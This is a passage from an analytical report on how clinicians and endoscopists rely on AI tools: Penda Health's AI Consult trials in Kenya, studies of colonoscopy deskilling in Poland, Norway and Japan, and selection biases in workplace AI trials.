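The clinical officer types notes during the visit. Each time she finishes an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or prescriptions, the software sends her notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that cover Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practice, with examples of problems for each colour of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her plan.

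OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) shows one such alert. A clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency or chronic disease, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. A doctor would probably rate the new record higher because it accounts for the abnormal result. But the list of tests did not change, so the clinician seems to have picked one of the suggested causes without testing for it, and the record doesn't show whether that cause was right.

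Also, AI Consult can only check what the officer types. If she doesn't ask about chest pain, or doesn't write down the answer, the model won't have that information.

### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. (The paper's two groups add up to 39,579, and the larger total seems to come from swapped digits.) Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive the alerts, so 57 clinicians received them and 49 did not. The tool ran silently for the second group so the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have seen. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

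OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge the care. They read 5,666 randomly chosen records without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Each record contained the history, vital signs, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan. The doctors scored each part of the care from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 meaning a clinically meaningful error. They never met the patients, so they could not discover a symptom that the clinician had missed. When two doctors rated the same record, they agreed about errors only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

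From March, when the main part of the study began, diagnostic errors were 16 percent lower with AI Consult (95 percent interval 7 to 24 percent) and treatment errors were 13 percent lower (7 to 18 percent). Calculated from the published figures, there were roughly 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with AI Consult and 35 without it, and roughly 49 treatment errors compared with 57. Errors in history-taking were about a third lower.

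The alerts had made much less difference in February. Clinicians often ignored them, and 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Treatment errors were 4 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval included zero. Penda then began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool more. Respected colleagues explained it and coached clinicians individually, and Penda told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the alerts and stayed near 40 percent among the rest. The 13 percent reduction in treatment errors came from the software and the campaign together, so a clinic that only switches on the software would probably see a smaller one.

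The campaign also makes the better records harder to interpret. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment, or sometimes by adding a missing detail to the record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the records. Its ratings showed a 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the doctors' ratings. They suggest that the difference may be because clinicians had already been writing for a language model.

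Clinicians who saw the alerts set off fewer of them over time. The share of visits with a red alert on the first check of any part of the record fell from 45 to 35 percent in this group and stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group, where alerts were counted but not shown. Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning, because the first check comes before any feedback on that part of the record. A change in the tool's settings probably did not cause the fall, since the other group had no similar drop. It is less clear what the clinicians learned. Missing vital signs set off a red alert, for example, so a clinician could reduce her alerts by recording measurements she was already taking, without getting better at diagnosis.

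The alerts were also still on, so Penda did not test unaided performance. It could have done so by hiding the alerts from the first group for a few weeks while continuing the silent count.

Eight days after each visit, Penda's staff phoned patients to ask how they felt. Among the 39 percent who answered, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet about 96 percent of these patients said they had improved. This may be partly because many common illnesses clear up by themselves and some of the errors were omissions, such as missing advice about follow-up.

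Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines, in the doctors' judgement, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12 percent). Someone who wanted an antibiotic and got one may be content even if it was useless.

### More failures in the count, fewer after adjustment

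*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool that began four days after the first study ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

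The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at an emergency department or higher-level facility, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the tool telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only 90. Two family doctors from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event, so they would probably never have seen a wrong prescription that had no noticeable consequences.

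Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). Yet the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, with a 95 percent interval of 0.55 to 1.08, which points towards fewer failures with the tool. The adjustment accounts for which clinic and which officer each patient saw, which matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

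An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can change:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

At each clinic, treatment fails less often with the tool. But most patients treated with the tool go to clinic A, where failures are common whoever treats them, so the combined failure rate is higher with the tool. The odds ratio is about 1.14 for the clinics combined and between 0.7 and 0.8 within each clinic.

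Something like this probably happened at Penda, but the article does not report the number of failures by clinic and group, which is needed to confirm it. A few busy officers with unusually many failures could have had the same effect, because the adjustment gives them less weight than the raw count does.

Adjusting for clinic and officer is the right approach, but the result still doesn't show that AI Consult prevents failures. The estimated effect is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they agree partly because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That fairly describes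 the adjusted ratio, but few readers would guess from it that the group with the tool had more failures before adjustment.

The panel rated 2,000 of the records, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Specific decisions did not clearly improve, however. Among patients with a fever, 42 percent of those with the tool and 46 percent of those without it received correct antibiotic treatment. Correct treatment could mean no antibiotics. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults assessed for it, compared with 5.5 percent for officers without it, and did not start treatment more often. The antibiotic comparison covers only 315 patients and the one on starting treatment only 285, too few to rule out a moderate benefit in either. The comparison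 of new diagnoses covers more than 5,000 adults, so a moderate benefit there is unlikely. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups.

### What officers did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, which gives an unusually direct measure of reliance in both directions. The doctors rated the advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it and judged whether that decision was justified. A flow diagram published by Agweyu and colleagues gives these counts:

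| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |

Officers at least partly followed 25 of the 42 pieces of unsafe advice (60 percent). They rejected unsafe advice almost twice as often as safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they followed unsafe advice in full about as often as safe advice. These rates are rough because there were only 42 pieces of unsafe advice. In a larger sample, the 60 percent could easily be 45 or 75 percent.

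Underreliance was far more common in absolute terms than overreliance. Officers ignored safe advice 206 times and followed only part of it another 532 times. The panel considered 71.6 percent of all the officers' decisions unjustified, including 92 percent of the decisions not to follow an alert and 85 percent of the decisions to follow one partly. It objected to only 15 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, so the 71.6 percent figure mostly reflects how often officers did less than the alert recommended.

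Some officers who ignored safe advice may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, so the panel couldn't always tell why they had ignored it. The patient might have been unable to pay for a test, or might already have left for the pharmacy, since some Penda clinicians used to complete their notes after the patient had moved on. One clinician interviewed for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which covers an earlier version of the tool, said it sometimes recommended medicines that weren't available in Kenya.

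That earlier version, which clinicians had to open with a button, seemed to produce more worrying results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The tool made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of these (58 percent) appeared at least partly in the final record. Clinicians acted on only 22 percent of the tool's beneficial advice.

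The comparison probably exaggerates how readily clinicians accepted bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that in many of them the model's advice matched a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician follows such advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually means changing the plan. Some of the difference between 58 and 22 percent may reflect people's tendency to leave a plan as it is.

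Reviewing only red alerts also leaves out the errors that AI Consult fails to flag. In the first study, the doctors found treatment errors in 34 percent of the visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, compared with 68 percent where it was red. These figures include visits where the tool ran silently. Neither study measured whether officers check their plans less carefully after seeing a green response, which would also be overreliance.

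### Why better records may not have changed outcomes

The tool may have improved what officers wrote more than what they did for patients. A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), tested this more directly. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

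Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients, using only the records. They found errors in 63 percent of the original plans, and the share fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The doctors who had examined these patients found errors in 93 percent of the original plans, and the share fell by 4 points after revision, which could be chance. Across all 450 patients with usable ratings, the examining doctors found errors in 64 percent of the original plans, and the share was 1 point lower in the revised ones. Laboratory tests also did not show that the revised plans detected more disease. Yet the health workers said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits.

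This is good evidence that records can improve without much visible improvement in care, but it doesn't prove that the academic doctors were wrong. The 59 patients were not a random sample, and the difference between 16 and 4 points is imprecise. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors expected larger gains from the extra care that the model recommended. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the examining doctors may have known better which treatment a patient would keep up.

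The Penda trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues had counted on the tool halving the failure rate. They planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 percent, so it could easily miss a fall of a quarter. The comparison group's failure rate was 2.0 percent, the same as they had planned for, although they say that failures were rarer than expected. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

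Some of the benefits may take longer than fourteen days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Without the alert, he might well have recovered from the cold within fourteen days and been counted as a success. Untreated high blood pressure also rarely causes a problem in that time.

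The comparison group may also have used AI Consult before the trial. Clinicians at all the clinics had access to the earlier version in 2024 and used it in 47 percent of consultations that summer. Half of Penda's clinicians then had the newer version until four days before the trial, and some of them presumably ended up in the comparison group. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have been more alike and any benefit would look too small. The benefit could instead look too large if they had come to depend on the tool and did worse work without it. Agweyu and colleagues do not list this earlier use as a limitation.

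The trial also had no new campaign to get officers to act on the alerts. In the first study, treatment errors had barely fallen before Penda's campaign began, so the trial may have tested a weaker version of the same intervention. Records in the trial were still rated better, which suggests that the alerts had some effect.

Mateen calls the trial's results "reassuring but also sobering" in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). He and colleagues conclude that AI Consult was safe and improved clinical decisions but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days. They think any benefit is probably modest. They expect better diagnosis and planning to help patients eventually, but warn that sustained reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills.

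The conclusion about short-term failure is sound, but "safe" is too strong. Agweyu and colleagues write that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The interval around that comparison runs from 70 percent lower odds with the tool to almost double the odds.

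## Colonoscopy: three studies of doctors' skill with the AI switched off

Polyp-detection software helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. It is relevant here because researchers have measured how well doctors who had used it for a period found growths in ordinary patients once the software was switched off. It is not generative AI, so its effects on doctors may not carry over to people who use chatbots.

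The three main studies come from Poland, Norway and Japan. In the Polish study, after AI was introduced, doctors working without it found growths in fewer patients than before. The other two studies found no such decline. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on all three, so the differing results do not come from rival research groups.

### What the adenoma detection rate counts

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and doctors usually remove the ones they find. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives the US target as 35 percent.

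The adenoma detection rate doesn't measure how many adenomas a doctor misses. If a doctor finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients, nobody knows how many of the other 75 had one. A falling rate can mean that the doctor is missing more, or that fewer patients have adenomas. The rate also counts each patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds, so it doesn't fall if the doctor becomes careless after finding the first one.

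A higher detection rate with AI may not prevent more cancer either, because many of the extra adenomas are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer cases or deaths.

### Poland: a fall within three months

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced the AI software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. The software then turned on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before the centres introduced the software with those done on days without it in about three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures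 at each centre after the software was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The odds ratio, adjusted for the patient's age and sex and the examining doctor, is 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

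On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, about 3 points higher than on days without it. Both rates were lower than before AI arrived, but someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI had raised detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of the software may have had a similar problem. If doctors in those trials did worse without AI because they used it on other patients, the trials exaggerated its benefit. Zhou objects that this depends on whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI, which varies between trials.

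The low rate on AI days is a reason to look for causes other than lost skill. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, the software raised detection from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, so the rate should have recovered more when it was on. A change in the patients would have lowered the rate on days with and without AI, but so would careless inspection, because the software can only mark what the camera shows.

The patients did change after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the second period. The centres gave the freed appointments to people waiting for diagnostic colonoscopies, and the number of these in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired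 or rushed the doctors. But the count leaves out screening examinations, so their total workload may have risen much less.

Differences between the patients in the two periods are harder to rule out as an explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 15 percent of younger ones, and patients in the second period were slightly younger. But that period also had more men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 percent of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a doctor who hurried would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

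The fall varied greatly between centres. The rates after AI in this table are calculated from the published totals:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived, on AI-free days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

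The centres that started with the highest detection rates fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. That explains the pattern better than the overall fall, because if chance alone had separated the centres, the two low ones should have risen, and they didn't. The fall was concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could be chance. The women did about a quarter of the later AI-free procedures but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. With so few doctors, a change in one or two people's patients or habits could matter a lot.

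Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy in both periods. This is only mildly reassuring, because the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

### Lost skill or less attention?

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, despite the word "deskilling" in their title. They think that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, these doctors could still find adenomas if they looked carefully. The study did not test the doctors on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps, which could have helped to distinguish inattention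 from lost skill.

The journal published several letters about the study. One of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as the paper and argues that doctors may have reallocated their skill. A doctor who trusts the software to spot polyps may concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall for it to examine. This would be harmless while the software worked. But doctors who had shifted their attention this way should have done well with the AI on, and their detection rate with it was still below the rate before AI. Differences between patients could have hidden an improvement, so the explanation remains possible, but the data don't support it.

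Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous, are easily missed, and were not counted in the Polish detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the decline might be larger for these lesions. They also call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, similarly treats the result as a signal from a single study with a weak design.

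*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, wrongly states that the Polish decline occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". Budzyń and colleagues report no such finding in the Polish study. Their least experienced doctor had eight years' experience, and they list the absence of less experienced doctors as a limitation. The editorial's mistake would make the study look like evidence about trainees, whom it did not include.

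### Norway: before, during and after

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Comparing each doctor's first and last phases tests whether using AI leaves a lasting change in unaided performance.

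The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, it needs no laboratory result. It includes serrated lesions but leaves out the smallest adenomas. Six doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after v. before (95% interval) |
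|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients while AI was on (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The experienced doctors did not clearly improve. Neither group changed clearly between the first and last phases.

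The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but its odds ratio, which adjusts for who did the colonoscopies, is almost exactly 1. As in the Kenyan trial, the mix of doctors was uneven, with three of the weaker detectors doing 44 percent of the group's colonoscopies before AI but only 12 percent after its removal.

It does not adjust for changes in the patients, however. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older (a median of 61, up from 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15 percent, down from 26). Both changes make polyps more likely, so a full adjustment would probably have lowered the estimate below 1.03. Even without full adjustment, the interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

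The result is also hard to interpret because the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first. Doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time, so no change could mean that AI had held them back. But they might have improved little even without AI, since Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI could have settled which explanation was right.

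*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who trained with AI with three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because the software's alerts had taught them to look carefully. But the study didn't assign the doctors at random, and with only three in each group, one talented trainee could produce the difference. The published interval of 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points is based on 6,000 patients and doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from studying only six doctors.

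Pedersen and colleagues also count six of the 13 doctors as deskilled, five as upskilled and two as unchanged. These labels are stronger than the data support. The experienced doctor with the largest fall went from 36.1 to 28.5 percent over more than 200 procedures in each phase, and even that fall could be chance.

### Japan: three years with AI in half the rooms

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tracked adenoma detection at a hospital in Yokohama from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had the software. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on age, sex, reason for the colonoscopy and how clean the bowel was, which left 2,356 patients in each group. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The study excluded procedures by novices.

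*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same study, reports that doctors found adenomas in 40.5 percent of patients with AI and 32.4 percent without it. That difference measures how much the software helped. To measure its effect on skill, the researchers kept a running tally of results on colonoscopies without AI. Each success moves the tally one way and each failure moves it the other, so a doctor who keeps beating the target eventually crosses the boundary for acceptable performance. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before AI crossed it. Those with lower rates stayed between that boundary and the one for unacceptable performance.

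The researchers conclude that strong detectors learned faster and that nobody's unaided detection declined. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because a doctor who is already above the target can cross the boundary just by continuing as before. But the analysis covers the period after AI arrived, so it could miss a drop in the first few weeks if detection then held steady. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from AI. The study has no group of doctors who went without AI for those three years.

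In a later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors had found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In his *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura puts high-grade adenomas, whose cells look close to cancer, at 4.6 percent without AI and 3.0 percent with it, and invasive cancers at 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it.

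These percentages are misleading if read as shares of patients. Okumura's counts are 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, or about 3.4 and 3.1 per 100 patients. The published percentages would make sense if Okumura divided by the number of growths found, roughly 1,700 without AI and 2,400 with it. The share of high-grade adenomas would then fall with AI because doctors find more harmless growths.

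There is still the gap in cancers, with 31 found without AI and 16 with it. Okumura replies that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to miss them either way, and that the patients probably differed in some way the study didn't measure. That explanation is more plausible than distraction, but it weakens his own study too. If the matching left one group with about twice as many cancers, it may also have left the groups with different numbers of adenomas. This mainly affects the comparison with and without AI. The trend in unaided detection depends more on whether the rooms without AI received similar patients each year.

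### Can the Polish and Norwegian results both be right?

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use around the unaided work | On other days | Ended before the last phase | In other rooms |
| Doctor's success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| Patients | More from the waiting list in the second period | Mix changed between phases | Matched between rooms |
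| Time span | About six months | Up to three and a half years | Three years |
| What decided whether AI was off | The date | The phase | The room |
| Doctors' awareness | In an AI trial; skill analysed afterwards | Agreed to take part | Study planned in advance |

The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 is only slightly below the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors, 0.76 to 1.12. From the Norwegian starting rate of 28.3 percent, an odds ratio of 0.69 would mean a fall to about 21 percent, and 0.76 a fall to about 23 percent. The Norwegian result therefore makes a fall of 7 points unlikely but is still compatible with one of 5.

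The Polish estimate is also uncertain, and the two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. By a rough calculation, the Norwegian odds ratio is 1.35 times the Polish one, with an interval from just under 1 to about 1.9. Chance could explain the difference, and so could the studies' different methods.

Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study can't test this, because it has no AI-free procedures from the middle phase and averages the results of the whole last phase. Comparing each doctor's first AI-free procedures in that last phase with later ones would begin to test it.

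The amount of use does not explain the results in any simple way. The experienced Norwegians each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI, while the Polish study counted about 39 per doctor, excluding screening examinations and the first procedures after AI arrived. If skill fell steadily with use, the Norwegians should probably have lost more. But they found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to the tool. Doctors who paid little attention to its marks would have kept practising the search themselves.

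The outcome measures could also fail to detect a real decline. The Polish doctors may have missed mostly tiny adenomas, which would fit the unchanged number of advanced ones. If so, the same decline in Norway would hardly affect a count of polyps of 5 millimetres or more.

The Norwegian doctors had agreed to take part and had attended a course on the study's procedures, so they may have searched more carefully than usual. The Polish researchers collected their data afterwards, which gave doctors less reason to make a special effort on AI-free days. The editorial on the Japanese study argues that observational studies suffer less from this problem than randomised trials, but doctors in either kind of study may make a special effort if they know that someone is measuring their detection. Being watched can restore attention but not a lost skill, so if the Polish decline was mainly inattention,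 a study whose doctors know about it could easily miss the same problem.

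## How selection and the choice of outcome shape the findings

The colonoscopy studies differ in who took part and what the researchers counted, and so do others. This table compares the main studies.

| Study | Who took part | What was randomised | Length | Evidence on errors | Skill without AI tested after AI use? | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents, US firm | Agents whom managers chose | Nothing in the main rollout | A few months | Repeat contacts, ratings | Speed only, in outages | Academics, with the firm's records |
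| Consultants, brand case | Volunteers | People | One hour | Known right answer | No | Academics and BCG |
| Consultants, data science | 986 consultants, of whom 487 finished | People | Up to three hours | Scored answers | Five questions | Researchers at BCG, OpenAI and universities |
| Government Digital Service | Staff of 12 public bodies; 36% answered | Nothing | Three months | Users' comments | No | Government |
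| Department for Work and Pensions | Volunteers and nominees; 48% answered | Nothing | Six months | Users' ratings | No | The department |
| Department for Business and Trade | 70% volunteers | 30% of licences | Three months | Errors users noticed; blind scores for 11 people | No | The department |
| Dillon and colleagues | Workers whom 66 firms recruited | People | Six months | None | No | Microsoft, with one Harvard researcher |
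| Becker and colleagues, both trials | Paid developers, who submitted their own tasks | Tasks | Several months each | Time spent on corrections | No | A research organisation |
| Cui and colleagues | Developers at three companies | People and teams | Two to eight months | Approvals, failed builds | No | The companies; two of six authors at Microsoft |
| Kenya, Korom and colleagues | Penda's clinicians | Clinicians | 11 weeks | Doctors' ratings of records | No | Penda and OpenAI |
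| Kenya, later trial | 103 clinical officers | Officers | 12 weeks | Treatment failures, ratings of records | No | Gates Foundation |
| Colonoscopy, Poland | 19 doctors at centres in an AI trial | Nothing | Six months | Growths found | Yes | Medical researchers |
| Colonoscopy, Norway | 13 doctors who agreed | Nothing | Up to 3.5 years | Growths found | Yes | Medical researchers |
| Colonoscopy, Japan | 53 doctors at one hospital | Nothing | Three years | Growths found | Yes | Medical researchers |

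Studies rarely both assign AI use at random and test skill. The colonoscopy researchers tested doctors without AI but did not assign it at random. Among the randomised studies in the table, only the data science experiment tested whether using AI had changed what people could do without it, and only after a few hours. The patent-lawyer trial did both over three months, but about a third of its lawyers did not complete everything, and incomplete participation can also introduce selection.

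### Volunteers may check more, or less

In an invented example, suppose an AI tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and 30 percent of staff volunteer to pilot it. The volunteers catch 80 percent of its errors, perhaps because they have experimented with such tools and know where the tools fail. Everyone else catches 50 percent.

*Volunteers: 5% × 0.20 = 1.0% of outputs contain an error that nobody caught.*

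*Everyone else: 5% × 0.50 = 2.5%.*

*Whole workforce: 0.30 × 1.0% + 0.70 × 2.5% = 2.05%.*

After the rollout, the rate of uncaught errors would be twice the rate in the pilot, even though the tool had not changed. But people may also volunteer because they trust AI. If the volunteers catch 50 percent of errors and the others catch 80 percent, the rate of uncaught errors is 2.5 percent in the pilot but 1.45 percent across the workforce. An evaluator who knows only that the volunteers are keen can't tell which case applies. The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the tool equally often and for the same work.

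Selection can bias results in different directions within one trial. When the Department for Work and Pensions adjusted for interest in AI and experience with it, the estimated time saving rose, but the estimated gain in job satisfaction fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated gain in people's satisfaction with their own work barely changed. If the adjustment is right, leaving it out would have understated the time saving and overstated the gain in job satisfaction. None of these measures shows whether people who are keen on AI catch more errors.

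The Department for Business and Trade was better placed to find out how volunteers differ from other staff, because it gave some licences to randomly chosen staff. Its published tests compare the two groups on satisfaction, willingness to recommend Copilot, hours of training and number of tasks recorded. The diaries also included questions about false information and time spent checking, but the tests did not cover the answers. Comparing them would have been imprecise, with only about 54 diaries from the randomly chosen staff, but more relevant to overreliance.

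Employers also choose whether to take part in trials. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, and the firms recruited the workers. All these firms wanted to be early adopters. Yet workers offered Copilot used it in an average of 6 percent of weeks at the least active firm and 75 percent at the most active. Differences between firms accounted for 26 percent of the variation in use, while workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents accounted for 12 percent. An average across keen firms may therefore be a poor forecast for any other firm, even a keen one.

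### Tasks that never enter the trial

In the second developer trial, people withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose, using numbers that are also invented, that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 60 percent of the time on 40 percent of them and 5 percent on the rest. AI would then save 27 percent of the time across all tasks, but if developers withheld every task of the first kind, the trial would measure a saving of only 5 percent.

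*The trial reports a saving of 5%.*

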